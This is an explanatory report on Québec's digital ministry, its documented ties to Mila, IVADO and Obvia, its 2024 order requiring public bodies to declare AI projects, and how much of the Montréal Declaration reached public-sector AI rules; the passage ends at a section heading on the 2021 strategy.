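# Québec's Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology and Montréal's AI institutions

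## What is the ministry, and whom does it deal with in Montréal?

The Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (Ministry of Cybersecurity and Digital Technology) is a Québec government department that opened on 1 January 2022 to coordinate digital technology and cybersecurity across the province's public bodies (its departments, agencies, schools and health institutions). From 2024 its minister also issued principles that these bodies are to follow when they use artificial intelligence. A new government, elected in October 2026, has put the ministry's staff under the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees spending and personnel, and is closing the ministry.

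The ministry grew out of the government's own computer services and took up AI later. Québec's best-known AI institutions are mostly in Montréal, and people there were debating the ethics of AI years before the ministry existed, but they did not necessarily write its rules.

### From the Treasury Board and back again

Before 2022, a unit in the Treasury Board's secretariat handled digital policy for the public service, and an agency called Infrastructures technologiques Québec ran shared computing infrastructure. Éric Caire, then minister delegate for digital transformation, wanted both in one ministry, and on 28 October 2021 the government tabled Bill 6 to create it. *Dépôt du projet de loi édictant la Loi sur le ministère* (2021), a press release from the Cabinet du ministre délégué à la Transformation numérique gouvernementale, promised that citizens could deal with the government online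 more efficiently. The National Assembly had adopted the bill by 2 December. *Le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique verra le jour* (2021), also from Caire's office, announced that digital technology was now a field of state action in its own right and that fighting cyberattacks was a state priority.

Most of the work that followed was coordination. Since 2021 each public body has had to draw up a digital transformation plan and update it every year. These plans then had to be aligned with the government's 2024–2028 digital strategy when it was adopted, according to the Gouvernement du Québec's *Cybersécurité et transformation numérique*, and a committee on the governance of information resources was to monitor progress. In May 2024 the cabinet approved a list of 33 priority digital projects proposed by the minister, according to the government's *Transformation numérique de l'administration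 publique* (2024). The list was meant to speed up work that served wider government priorities such as health and education.

The same laws give the minister authority over AI. The ministry's founding act sets out its mission, and the law on the governance of information resources (chapter G-1.03) lets the minister direct public bodies, including by setting requirements or orientations through a ministerial order, or *arrêté*. The Statement of Principles on responsible AI was issued as such an order in June 2024, and a new version replaced it in December 2025.

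These powers cover how public bodies manage and use technology. They apply to a hospital that buys an AI system, but a Montréal laboratory does not fall under them merely because it invents one for a private company. A research institute might advise on the text of an order, but the minister had the legal authority to issue it without the institute's agreement.

In 2025, the National Assembly added section 5.2 to the ministry's founding act through a law on national digital identity, according to a Gouvernement du Québec cabinet memorandum on digital sovereignty. The memorandum was meant to protect the state's autonomy in digital matters and provide a basis for later policies. About a year later, the ministry was set to disappear.

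### The dismantling of 2026

Caire resigned as minister in February 2025 over SAAQclic, the online platform of Québec's automobile insurance board, whose costs had far exceeded the original plan. The Gouvernement du Québec's *AJUSTEMENT AU CONSEIL DES MINISTRES* (2025) named Gilles Bélanger as the new minister on 28 February.

Government computer projects were an issue again in the 2026 election campaign. In September the Parti Québécois (PQ), then in opposition, promised to audit every government IT project under way after the costs of another large one had soared, as Paradis (2026) reported in *Explosion des coûts*. Its platform also proposed a new agency, Cyberdéfense Québec, to protect critical infrastructure. Hackfest Communication (2026) compared the parties' digital promises in *Élection québécoise 2026* and found neither a budget nor a timetable for the agency. It also noted that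 the ministry and its cybersecurity centre already existed, and that the PQ had not explained what the new agency would add. Within a month of the vote, the PQ was dismantling the ministry.

The PQ won the 5 October election. Alain Therrien became president of the Treasury Board and, by 2 November, was responsible for all of the ministry's personnel. About 2,000 civil servants were transferred, according to *Sébastien D’Astous explique comment il compte «dégraisser» l’État* (Bherer and Gervais, 2026).

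The government moved the ministry's staff before changing the statute that created it. Therrien's office confirmed to the public broadcaster Radio-Canada that the changes were already in force but would require a legislative amendment, according to 95.7 KYK's *Le Québec envoie-t-il un signal de vulnérabilité aux pirates du monde entier ?* (2026). Québec's Executive Power Act allows the cabinet to move functions and services between ministers by order, so a reorganisation can begin before the legislature acts. However, only the National Assembly can abolish a ministry that has its own act.

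Opposition parties reacted strongly, and Québec solidaire, a left-wing party, accused the PQ of flouting principles. Bélanger and former managers of the ministry also denounced the changes, and Bélanger suspected they were meant to cut jobs. Bélanger had run the ministry and was not a neutral judge of its closure, but the suspicion was plausible. Sébastien D'Astous, the minister delegate for government efficiency, told Noovo Info the same day that the government would eliminate some posts across the state and reassign other employees. D'Astous insisted that the aim was to remove absurd paperwork, not to cut services, and promised to start with "small bites". The interview included no figure for the ministry's own staff.

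95.7 KYK asked the cybersecurity specialist Steve Waterhouse whether closing a ministry with "cybersecurity" in its name could make hackers think Québec is vulnerable. That depends far more on what happens to the ministry's people and systems than on its name. If the same teams keep doing the same work under Therrien, the main change is who is in charge, but the change is much bigger if many of them leave.

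The transfer changes who is in charge of AI in public bodies sooner than it changes the rules. Moving civil servants does not repeal a ministerial order, and the Statement of Principles remains in force after the people who wrote it are transferred. A later minister could still replace it, as happened in December 2025.

Anne Nguyen is probably the minister to watch. Premier Paul St-Pierre Plamondon named Nguyen minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs on 21 October 2026, CIME reported in *Anne Nguyen hérite de 2 ministères* (2026). Nguyen, a Harvard graduate, had just won the riding of Prévost, north of Montréal, and St-Pierre Plamondon had praised the candidate's AI expertise during the campaign. Nguyen had earlier been AI director at the Innovation Council, which ran the province's consultation on governing AI. The appointment puts someone from Québec's AI policy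 circles in the cabinet, though in a junior position under Therrien. Because it came after both versions of the Statement of Principles, it is more useful for judging where the rules may go than for explaining their origins.

### The Montréal institutions, and one from Québec City

**Mila** is the research institute that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, started as a laboratory at the Université de Montréal in 1993. It is now a non-profit built around that university and McGill, with professors from other Québec universities. Valérie Pisano became its president and chief executive in 2018, and Hugo Larochelle succeeded Bengio as scientific director in 2025. Its researchers study machine learning and train graduate students, and its staff help companies apply the results. The federal government pays for part of this through its national AI strategy, under which Mila is one of three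 national institutes. The province and industry partners pay for much of the rest.

A provincial grant to an AI laboratory is not, on its own, evidence of a tie to the digital ministry, which wrote the rules for public bodies. The large multi-year grant to Mila that Québec announced in 2018 came from the economy ministry, then under Dominique Anglade, before the digital ministry existed. The two portfolios are still separate. Stéphane Paquet is minister of economic development, innovation and energy in the Gouvernement du Québec's *Conseil des ministres* and is also responsible for the Montréal region, while Nguyen is responsible for AI and digital affairs.

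**IVADO**, unlike Mila, is a consortium of universities, though some researchers belong to both. The Université de Montréal leads it, with Polytechnique Montréal, HEC Montréal, McGill and Université Laval as partners. Luc Vinet, a mathematical physicist and former rector of the Université de Montréal, took over as chief executive in 2021. IVADO funds research projects, runs courses and connects academics with organisations that want to use AI. Its main funder has been the federal Canada First Research Excellence Fund, which gave it major awards in 2016 and 2023.

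**Obvia** is a Québec-wide network of researchers who study the effects of AI and digital technology on society. It is based at Université Laval in Québec City, so it is not strictly a Montréal body, though people often list it as one, perhaps because many of its members work at Montréal universities. Its members include lawyers, philosophers, health researchers and computer scientists. The Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding agency, chose the Laval-led project in 2018 and finances the network. Lyse Langlois, a Laval professor who works on ethics, was its first director.

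**The Montréal Declaration** is a set of ethical principles for developing and using AI. Individuals and organisations can sign it voluntarily, but signing creates no legal duty. The Université de Montréal launched the project in November 2017, and the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac led the work. Members of the public and specialists discussed a first draft in workshops before the university published the final version in December 2018. A principle from the Declaration becomes an official expectation for a public body in Québec only if someone with legal authority puts it into an instrument such as a ministerial order.

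**The Innovation Council** (Conseil de l'innovation du Québec) was the closest of the five to government. The province set it up to advise on innovation policy and encourage companies and public organisations to innovate. Luc Sirois led it from 2020 as chief innovator. Its money and mandates came from the economy ministry's side of government. It could consult and recommend but not issue orders to public bodies, so its advice on AI could bind a school or hospital only if a minister took it up.

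## Which agreements and advisory roles link the ministry to Mila, IVADO and Obvia?

The ministry has few documented ties to the three institutes, and none is a contract. One of its officials was on the programme of an Obvia conference in April 2026, and one of its ministers attended a funding announcement for Mila. IVADO has worked with the Treasury Board's secretariat, then a separate department. The ministry signed two agreements on AI in the summer of 2026, but they were with Université Laval and the government of Alberta.

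### Mila

Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2024-25*, an overview of the institute's work up to the autumn of 2025, does not mention the ministry. The report does cover meetings with politicians at ALL IN, a large AI conference that Mila organised in Montréal with the industry cluster Scale AI. The only Québec minister it lists is Christine Fréchette, then responsible for the economy.

The ministry could have been involved in some of Mila's policy work without anyone publicising it. Since 2024, Mila and CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, have run a programme that advises policymakers on AI. The programme has helped more than 20 public and civil-society organisations. Mila also set up a fellowship that paired 13 experts, some of them from government, with its researchers. The report does not name the organisations or the fellows' employers.

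Training could also link the ministry to Mila. The web page for Mila's *Rapport d'impact 2025-2026* advertises a course on AI and productivity in the public service but lists no clients. In January 2025, the ministry bought an introductory course on generative AI from Novaconcept, a training company.

Éric Caire appeared in public with Mila at least once while running the ministry, when he accompanied the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, to the announcement of $21 million for the institute, according to CNW's *Intelligence artificielle (IA)*. As with the 2018 grant, though, funding the institute was the economy minister's job. Jean Boulet, another economy minister, was in the photo when Mila publicised a provincial grant of $36 million.

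Other parts of the Québec state have signed formal agreements with Mila. In June 2024 the province's financial regulator began a three-year partnership with Mila on AI in finance, which the two announced together (Autorité des marchés financiers et Mila, 2024). The ministry also publicises such agreements, including one with the cybersecurity group Cybereco that includes a seat on the group's board (CNW, *Le gouvernement du Québec devient membre de Cybereco*). If the ministry had signed a similar agreement with Mila, one of them would probably have announced it.

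### IVADO

IVADO has a documented project on AI in public bodies, but with the Treasury Board's secretariat rather than the ministry. *Inventaire des questions juridiques liées à l'intelligence artificielle dans les marchés publics* (Larouche and Lunardi, 2026), the project's first result, came out in August 2026 and maps the legal questions that AI raises in public procurement. Pierre Larouche, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, and Emma Lunardi, a doctoral student there, compared Québec's rules with those of the federal government, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom.

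In response to the secretariat's comments, the authors concentrated on AI used during tendering and on what they call incidental AI, meaning AI inside a product or service that a public body did not set out to buy as AI. A hospital might buy scheduling software, for example, and find that it contains a predictive model. A second document will give public buyers practical recommendations. It will cover signs of collusion between bidders' algorithms and whether bidders must disclose their use of AI. The inventory does not include a budget for the project.

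The ministry ran a catalogue of cloud services that public bodies could buy without a public tender, and it planned to add more AI products. It could have used IVADO's legal work on a closely related problem, but there is no sign that it took part in that work.

This distinction will now be harder to see because the ministry's former staff and the secretariat that worked with IVADO answer to the same minister, Alain Therrien. That may well bring the former ministry staff closer to IVADO, but the IVADO project began before they moved.

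### Obvia

Obvia has the clearest direct link to the ministry, though a modest one. On 15 April 2026 it held a one-day conference at Université Laval on digital sovereignty, a state's control over its own data and technology. *La souveraineté numérique au Québec* (Obvia, 2026), the conference programme, lists a presentation by Sébastien Rivard of the ministry in the first session. Guillaume Beaumier of the École nationale d'administration publique then gave a lecture and moderated a panel that included Pierre Trudel, a law professor at the Université de Montréal.

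Digital sovereignty was a government priority at the time, so the ministry had an obvious reason to send someone. But Rivard was there to present the subject to researchers, and the programme is not evidence that Obvia advised the ministry on its AI rules.

Obvia's members also comment on the ministry's legislation without working for the ministry. In January 2025, the brief *Pour une identité numérique québécoise au service des citoyens* (Loiseau, Caron and colleagues, 2025) made recommendations on Bill 82, the digital identity bill that later amended the ministry's founding act. Hugo Loiseau, a politics professor at the Université de Sherbrooke, is an associate researcher at Obvia. He and his colleagues submitted the brief to a committee of the National Assembly, as any group invited to a hearing would. Obvia addressed its own 2026 brief to Québec's ombudsman rather than to the ministry.

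### Partners without names

The ministry often promised to work with outside experts, but it rarely identified them. *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025), the ministry's plan for AI in the public service, committed it to studying how AI could narrow the digital divide "in partnership" with Québec's AI ecosystem. The ministry also planned to work with the environment ministry and university researchers to develop tools for assessing the environmental impact of AI projects.

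Mila, IVADO and Obvia are all part of that ecosystem, and some of their members may be among the researchers, but the plan names none of the three. It does name the Innovation Council, because the ministry drew on its recommendations. Since the ministry was evidently willing to credit an outside adviser, I would not take the word "ecosystem" as strong evidence that any of the three advised it.

The ministry devoted the 2025 edition of its annual public event, numériQc, to AI and held it online on 18 March. The Cabinet du ministre de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Le ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique célèbre la cinquième édition* (2025) reports more than 2,000 attendees and about ten talks on subjects such as AI governance and generative AI. The press release does not list the speakers, so it does not show whether Mila, IVADO or Obvia took part.

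The branch of the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique responsible for partnerships and AI wrote *Les grandes tendances en transformation numérique dans les administrations publiques*, a paper from July 2026. Its reference list consists of works by the OECD and four consulting and technology firms (Deloitte, KPMG, Capgemini and NTT DATA), with nothing from Mila, IVADO or Obvia. The paper is only a few pages long and deals with international trends, so this is weak evidence about whom the branch consulted. It also refers to early work on a new government AI strategy, which would have been a natural occasion to involve the institutes. None of these documents mentions a seat for any of the three on a ministry committee.

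### The list of AI contracts

In July 2025 someone used Québec's access-to-information law to ask the ministry for all its AI contracts since 2019. The ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2025) replied on 15 August with a list of four contracts.

| Supplier | Amount | Start date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOM | $31,900 | 25 September 2024 | Public consultation on digital identity and AI in government services |
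| Lexrock | $100,000 | 15 January 2025 | Professional expertise in AI |
| Novaconcept | $48,175 | 20 January 2025 | Introductory training on generative AI |
| Edgenda | $122,500 | 3 March 2025 | Advice on emerging technologies, including AI |

The total is about $302,600, and all the suppliers are companies. The list is good evidence that the ministry was not paying Mila, IVADO or Obvia for AI work under a contract in that period. It is much less useful for identifying other relationships, because it leaves out grants, unpaid agreements to share knowledge, and unpaid work such as a professor commenting on a draft order. The list also stops in July 2025, before the agreements with Alberta and Université Laval.

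The AI list may leave out some AI work done under larger computing contracts. In February 2026, the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2026) released a longer list, which covers professional-services contracts of $25,000 or more. It includes the Lexrock contract and an $8.2 million contract with the consulting firm Levio to help set up a government development platform. The ministry planned to offer AI services to public bodies through a platform of this kind, but Levio is not on the AI list.

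The ministry also paid the Institut du Nouveau Monde, a non-profit that specialises in public participation, $75,987 to evaluate government consultations and propose a method for holding them online. Non-profit status would therefore not have ruled out a contract with a research institute.

### Who ran the 2024 pilots?

On 29 February 2024, Caire announced three pilot projects. One was a chatbot to help people find data on Données Québec, the government's open-data site. The other two were meant to automate checking suppliers' bills and enrolling civil servants in group insurance.

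The ministry's own staff did the work. The ministry had set up a centre for AI and automation in June 2023, which became part of its Centre québécois d'excellence numérique in January 2024. By late November 2024 the AI centre had 21 people, 11 of them students or interns, according to an access-to-information reply from the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2024). The team worked mainly in Québec City and Montréal. The ministry moved $701,000 to the centre from elsewhere in its budget. Besides the chatbot and the automation projects, the centre was helping the registrar of civil status issue death certificates faster.

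Some of the students may have come from Montréal's AI programmes, but the reply does not list their universities. Even if some did, hiring a student is different from having an agreement with an institute.

An internal note from November 2024, which the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique (2026) released in July 2026, describes how the pilots went badly. For the two automation projects, the team built prototypes with Power Automate, a Microsoft tool for simple office tasks, and tested them in the summer of 2024. The team had trouble getting data, and the employees who knew the processes had little time to help. Reading PDF documents required an expensive extra feature. The ministry also had too little in-house expertise to identify alternatives and could not offer technical support if something broke. It decided it was not ready to put the tools into regular use.

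The more ambitious chatbot was supposed to use generative AI to answer questions in French about some 1,400 datasets. The team tested it from March to August 2024, but it was slow and handled complex questions poorly. Suppliers' terms of use kept the team from using commercial language models and the graphics processors it needed. In early autumn the ministry decided not to launch the chatbot.

The note mentions no outside research institute and attributes the work to the ministry's own centre. The ministry blacked out parts of the note, so it does not completely rule out outside involvement. The admission about expertise is striking in a province with so many AI researchers. Mila or IVADO might have helped with the language model, but probably not with access to data or the shortage of staff time.

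The ministry then planned a chatbot for the main government site, Quebec.ca, with a first public version due in December 2026. The government dropped that too, according to L'Écho de Laval's *Québec écarte des projets en IA et automatisation dans la fonction publique* (2026). Jonathan Kelly, the ministry's assistant deputy minister for partnerships and AI, defended the government's record in an August interview with La Presse Canadienne, *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire* (2026). He said that public bodies were still testing chatbots internally, for example to help call-centre staff find answers faster, and that there was no date for opening them to the public.

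Kelly also reported that 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 AI projects by June 2026. Some of those bodies may well work with a Montréal institute, but that would link the institute to a particular hospital or agency, not necessarily to the ministry.

### The agreement with Université Laval

On 21 August 2026, Université Laval (2026) announced that the ministry had agreed to provide $2.1 million over two years for the university's help with experiments, with an option to add $1 million for a third year. That is about seven times the combined value of the four AI contracts.

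The money is for a secure test environment where teams from the public service and the university can try out uses of AI. Université Laval's Institut intelligence et données, a research institute for AI and data science, will help supervise the experiments and pass on what the teams learn. The university's chief information officer, Nicolas Gagnon, stressed the need for suitable computing power and clear governance, two areas where the ministry's own pilots had run into trouble.

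Neither Obvia nor a Montréal institute appears in the announcement. The agreement draws on a Laval institute with technical expertise, which is separate from Obvia, a network of 19 post-secondary institutions also based at Laval. Researchers often belong to several of these groups, so an Obvia or IVADO member could work on the project without either organisation being a party to the agreement.

The agreement was about ten weeks old when Therrien took charge of the ministry's staff. Its future now presumably depends on the Treasury Board.

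### The agreement with Alberta

France-Élaine Duranceau, then Québec's minister of cybersecurity and digital technology, signed the province's AI agreement with Alberta in Québec City on 14 July 2026. The other signatories were Jean Boulet, who was responsible for Canadian relations, and Nate Glubish, Alberta's technology minister. Each province appoints two members to a steering committee, which will draw up a work plan and look for joint pilot projects, according to the Government of Alberta's *Alberta and Quebec join forces to put AI to work* (2026). The agreement lasts five years, and either province can leave with 60 days' notice.

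Duranceau told La Presse Canadienne that Québec and Alberta had been discussing AI since 2022 (*Le Québec et l'Alberta signent un partenariat en matière d'intelligence artificielle*, 2026). Their AI partnership involves no financial commitment. The provinces will share policies, training materials and, where it makes sense, source code.

Alberta's announcement mentions neither Mila nor Amii, Mila's counterpart in Edmonton. The provinces were mostly interested in each other's experience of using AI inside government. Alberta's AI academy, for instance, has trained more than 2,000 public servants since September 2025. The documented sources of AI training for Québec's ministry are Novaconcept and, since July 2026, Alberta, though the ministry may also have asked Mila or IVADO informally for similar courses.

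## How did the 2023–2024 consultation on AI reach the ministry's decisions?

The Innovation Council's consultation is the best-documented way that people from Mila, IVADO and Obvia could have influenced the ministry. It began in April 2023 and led to a report, *Prêt pour l'IA* ("Ready for AI"), on 5 February 2024. Twenty-three days later, Éric Caire ordered public bodies to declare their AI projects, and the ministry presented this as a response to the report. But the government had been planning something similar since 2021, and it did much less about the Council's bigger proposals.

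### Who ran the consultation?

Pierre Fitzgibbon, then economy minister, asked the Council to consult on how Québec should govern AI. The digital ministry did not commission the work, and the Council delivered its report to the economy ministry.

The two chose six themes, according to the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's *Rapport d'activités final* (2024), and the Council recruited 15 people to lead the discussions. Nearly 250 experts took part in workshops, interviews and discussion groups. A public questionnaire, open from 8 June to 14 July 2023, received 422 valid responses. About 1,500 people registered for a forum on 2 November, and about 250 of them came in person.

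The heads of all three institutes were among the 15 leaders:

- Valérie Pisano of Mila led the group on Québec's role in international AI governance with Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal.
- Luc Vinet of IVADO worked on investment in research and business with Rémi Quirion of the Fonds de recherche du Québec and Julien Billot of Scale AI.
- Lyse Langlois of Obvia covered AI's effects on democracy, culture and the environment with Jocelyn Maclure of the province's science ethics commission and Sophie Fallaha of a Montréal centre of expertise in AI.

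None of them led the group on the state's own use of AI, the subject closest to the ministry's work. Its leaders were Kathy Malas of a regional health authority, Monique Brodeur of the province's education advisory council and Robert Luong of Hydro-Québec, the state electricity company. Its expert advisers included Anne Nguyen, then at a Montréal university hospital and now minister delegate for AI. None of the listed advisers represented Mila, IVADO or Obvia, although one of them, Université Laval professor Steve Jacob, was also an Obvia associate.

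People who had worked on the Montréal Declaration also contributed to other groups. Marc-Antoine Dilhac advised the jobs group. Christophe Abrassart, a design professor who had helped run the Declaration's public workshops, advised Langlois's group.

The institutes' leaders could still influence the advice on government, because all 15 leaders worked with the Council on the recommendations in joint sessions that ran until late November. Obvia (2024) later called itself one of the key actors in the consultation, which seems fair given Langlois's role. But two Council staff members, Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte and Réjean Roy, were the report's main authors, and there is no record of who proposed which recommendation.

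The ministry also took part in the consultation. The Council listed six ministry employees, including Jonathan Kelly, as collaborators, and met the ministry on 11 August 2023 to discuss the state's use of AI. The ministry therefore probably knew roughly what the Council would recommend.

### What was the ministry already planning?

*Le potentiel et les exigences de l'adoption de l'IA dans l'administration publique*, an October 2023 background paper by the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, includes a progress table for the government's 2021 AI strategy. The ministry, which was responsible for carrying out the strategy, supplied the information in the table. By August 2023, the ministry had recruited a small team of AI experts, opened a testing laboratory and finished a first analysis of the law.

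The ministry also planned to publish a "portrait" of how public bodies used AI. It had added questions about AI to their digital transformation plans and was still collecting and analysing the answers. It had also begun preliminary work on a governance framework setting out who was responsible for AI systems and how public bodies should protect personal information. The Council recommended much the same things a few months later, so the ministry's later work on them is not strong evidence that the consultation changed its plans.

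The paper also shows closer ties between the ministry and Obvia than the 2026 conference talk does. Obvia and the École nationale d'administration publique were helping to document how governments elsewhere used AI. In 2022 the ministry put $10 million into an education data project with research partners, partly to identify pupils' difficulties earlier. The paper cites an Obvia web page announcing that the network was a partner, but does not say how much of the money, if any, went to Obvia. Obvia worked with the ministry on both projects, but neither involved advising on the rules for AI.

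IVADO was developing a chatbot with Revenu Québec, the tax agency, to help its staff give people better information. Hydro-Québec's research institute had worked with Mila on managing the electricity grid. Both projects were with other parts of the state, and the ministry had no evident role in them.

The 2021 strategy had also promised an advisory committee of officials and people from Québec's AI ecosystem. By August 2023, the plan was for committees of officials from several ministries to start that autumn, with support from outside experts. The progress table does not name the experts, though people from Mila, IVADO or Obvia would have been obvious choices.

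### What did the Council recommend?

*Prêt pour l'IA* (Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy, 2024) made 37 recommendations, 12 of which were priorities. The most ambitious was to adopt a framework law on AI, with principles like those in the Montréal Declaration. The law would cover companies as well as public bodies, and an authority independent of the cabinet would enforce it. The ministry could not have carried out this recommendation alone, because its powers cover only public bodies.

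The chapter on the state was closer to the ministry's work. The Council thought the 2021 strategy was a good start but out of date, since the government had written it before ChatGPT. It recommended a guide to generative AI for civil servants and a public register of the AI systems government uses. The register would describe each system's main characteristics, purpose, functions and effects. Gagnon-Turcotte and Roy expected it to draw on information the ministry had already begun to collect.

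They also wanted Québec to adopt its own versions of two federal tools. The first, a directive on automated decisions, lets an AI system make a final decision about someone only if the decision will have little impact, and requires federal institutions to tell people when they use AI to make or support a decision. The second is a risk assessment questionnaire with more than 50 questions about a system's risks and more than 30 about how to reduce them.

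The federal directive does not cover chatbots that only communicate with the public. The Council wanted Québec's version to cover every AI system in government, including those. Independent evaluators would check high-impact systems before and after launch, and the government would publish the results. Suppliers could not use trade secrets to block an evaluation. The Council intended these rules as a stopgap until the framework law passed.

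The most expensive proposal for the state was a fund called "IA pour le Québec". The Council found that government had started few AI projects, partly because there was no money for them. It suggested at least $100 million to $120 million a year for the fund, based on US federal spending on AI contracts, adjusted for Québec's population. It also asked the government to set up a temporary steering committee within three months to plan how to carry out the recommendations.

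### The order of February 2024

Caire signed order 2024-01 on 28 February. It covers AI that a public body already had on that date, AI it acquires later, and projects under way, according to the official text from Publications du Québec (2024). Public bodies had to send their first declarations to the government's chief information officer, who was also the ministry's deputy minister, by 15 June 2024. Declarations have been due by 15 June every year since.

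The ministry announced the order the next day, along with its three pilot projects, in the press release *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024). The release explicitly presents compulsory declarations as a response to the proposal for a register. In it, Luc Sirois, who had led the consultation, praised Caire's leadership.

The press release also presents the ministry's new AI centre of expertise as a response to two other recommendations, on training civil servants and funding strategic projects. The centre's $701,000 was less than one per cent of what the Council wanted the government to spend each year. The centre could help public bodies plan projects, but it could not replace the fund.

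### How does a declaration differ from a register?

A declaration is information a public body sends to the ministry. It helps officials see what other parts of government are doing, but the public learns nothing from it unless the ministry publishes it. A register like the one the Council proposed is for the public, and should explain each system well enough for people to understand how it might affect them.

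On 8 November 2024, the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique published some of the information on public bodies' AI projects in its *Public portrait of the uses of AI in the Quebec public administration*, which it updates yearly. The portrait lists each project's name, responsible public body, ministerial portfolio, expected benefits and status (in development or in use). It also places each project in one of ten categories, such as image processing or decision support.

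If a hospital declared a system that helps decide which patients doctors should see first, the dataset would show that the hospital has a decision-support system and what it hopes to gain from it. The dataset has no field for the system's risks, the data it uses or its effects on patients. It discloses more than a private declaration would, but much less than the register the Council had in mind.

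For security reasons, the ministry leaves out cybersecurity projects and replaces the names of products and suppliers with generic ones. This makes sense for cyberdefence, since a list of the government's tools could help attackers. It is less convincing for suppliers in general, because the ministry has released lists of contracts that name them.

The dataset may also have come more from the ministry's earlier plans than from the Council. The ministry had already intended to publish a portrait of AI use, and the dataset's French title calls it a "public portrait", almost exactly the wording of the measure in the 2021 strategy. The order probably made the information more complete, because it made declaring AI projects compulsory.

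Kelly's June 2026 count, in *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*, was at least 434 projects from 156 public bodies. These are not necessarily all working systems, because public bodies also declare projects still in development, and a laboratory or a purchase of computers for AI can count as a project.

### The union's criticism

The Syndicat de la fonction publique et parapublique du Québec (SFPQ), a public service union with about 43,000 members, had advised the Council's group on the state's use of AI. In April 2024 it sent the ministry an unsolicited opinion on the order, *Considérations sur l'arrêté 2024-01 du ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique*. The union welcomed compulsory declarations as a step forward but argued that they did not go far enough.

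The union complained mainly about secrecy. It wrote that departments often failed to tell it about technology projects that would change its members' work, and that it was extremely hard to find out how much AI work they were contracting out. The government already had an online table of IT projects, but the union found it vague and mostly concerned with costs and delays. The table also omitted some projects that the union had learned about by taking part in the Council's consultation.

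The SFPQ asked the ministry to publish everything that public bodies declared, in a register, and to update it twice a year. It also wanted public bodies to declare:

- an analysis of each system's risks and expected effects
- details of any subcontracting
- the system's source code.

The demand for risk analyses seems the strongest, because it is hard to judge a system from its expected benefits alone. The demand for source code is more difficult, because a public body may not have the code for a product it buys, and publishing the code could expose security flaws. The ministry could have required declarations of source code without publishing it, but the union wanted everything in the register.

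The union also wanted the same obligations to apply to all state enterprises. The order left out Hydro-Québec, a state enterprise that employed one of the three people who had led the Council's work on AI in government.

Its broader requests included an AI framework with all the principles of the Montréal Declaration, and an observatory where unions, independent experts and users of public services would follow the use of AI in government. It also wanted the ministry to guarantee that people could still get services without going online.

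The union asked for a written answer within 30 days and complained that the ministry had ignored some of its earlier messages. It is unclear whether the ministry replied. The dataset released seven months later met part of the demand for publication but did not include risk analyses, subcontracting details or source code.

### What happened to the other recommendations?

The ministry's 2024–2026 plan lists the Council's report as one of its three sources, along with the needs of public bodies and good practice in other governments. The table below compares some of the Council's main recommendations with what the ministry did.

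| The Council's recommendation | The ministry's response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Compulsory declarations | Public dataset since November 2024, with less detail |
| Guide to generative AI | Guidance and training | Good-practice guide, then guidelines in 2025 |
| Telling people when they deal with AI | Plan to make disclosure compulsory | Unclear |
| Directive and risk assessment tool | Plan to propose a directive and develop a tool | Unclear |
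| Fund of at least $100 million a year | Centre of expertise | Centre opened, with far less money |
| Framework law and independent authority | Plan to study the legal framework | Neither is in the plan |

"Unclear" in the table means that the ministry committed to act, but it is uncertain whether it finished the work before its staff moved to the Treasury Board.

The disclosure rule would be the most visible to the public. It would require public bodies to identify clearly which of their services use AI and to label images, video and audio they make with generative AI. Transparency was already an expectation under the June 2024 Statement of Principles, but the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique planned to make it an obligation.

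The planned directive follows the Council's advice fairly closely. It would set out who is responsible for AI in public bodies and govern how they use it, especially in automated decisions. The risk tool would check a system against the law and the Statement of Principles. However, the plan does not mention the independent evaluations or the publication of their results, which would have let people outside government check whether a system worked as promised.

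Generative AI is the area where the ministry clearly did more than plan. It issued guidelines (ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique, 2025) and separate rules restricting virtual assistants that use generative AI. Before deploying one, a public body must consider the effect on its budget, and it must make its staff aware of the ethical and security issues. Free chatbots had made the technology an urgent problem for every government by 2023, so the ministry might well have acted without the Council's advice.

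The plan's only legislative commitment was to keep studying how existing laws apply to AI and to draft changes "if required". The Council had wanted the government to start work on a framework law without delay. A year after the report, the ministry was still analysing the question, and its own rules were based on ministerial orders.

The strategy behind the plan runs until 2026. Alain Therrien and Anne Nguyen are now responsible for any unfinished measures, and can complete them, put them in a new strategy or drop them.

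## How much of the Montréal Declaration is in Québec's public-sector AI rules?

Québec's 2021 strategy for AI in government took its definitions from the Montréal Declaration, but the Declaration is much less evident in the rules that followed. Neither edition of the ministry's Statement of Principles mentions it. The texts agree on a good deal, but both editions leave out most of the Declaration's provisions on public control of AI.

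### How did the Declaration get its ten principles?

The Université de Montréal team began in November 2017 with a draft based on seven values: autonomy, justice, well-being, privacy, democracy, knowledge and responsibility. It then held about 15 workshops with more than 500 members of the public, experts and other interested people, according to Dilhac and Abrassart's *Démarche et méthodologie* (2018). Participants discussed scenarios set in 2025, such as how self-driving cars should share the street, and suggested ways to regulate AI before then.

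The draft changed considerably. Concerns about justice led to separate principles on equity and diversity, and the team added solidarity, prudence and environmental sustainability. Participants also suggested a principle of explainability, meaning that people should be able to understand and respond to an algorithm's decision. This became part of the democratic participation principle in the final version. Most participants wanted a human to make the final decision when someone's fundamental interests were at stake.

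The Montréal Declaration's ten final principles are well-being, respect for autonomy, privacy, solidarity, democratic participation, equity, diversity, prudence, responsibility and sustainable development. Déclaration de Montréal IA responsable's *La Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018) divides them into 62 clauses, some very specific. Under these clauses, for example, only a human may decide to kill, and AI should not encourage cruelty towards robots that look like people or animals.

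The Declaration's credits list 18 drafters, several of them from the institutes. Yoshua Bengio was then scientific director of both Mila and IVADO, and two other drafters worked for IVADO. Another drafter, Lyse Langlois, went on to lead Obvia.

### The 2021 strategy

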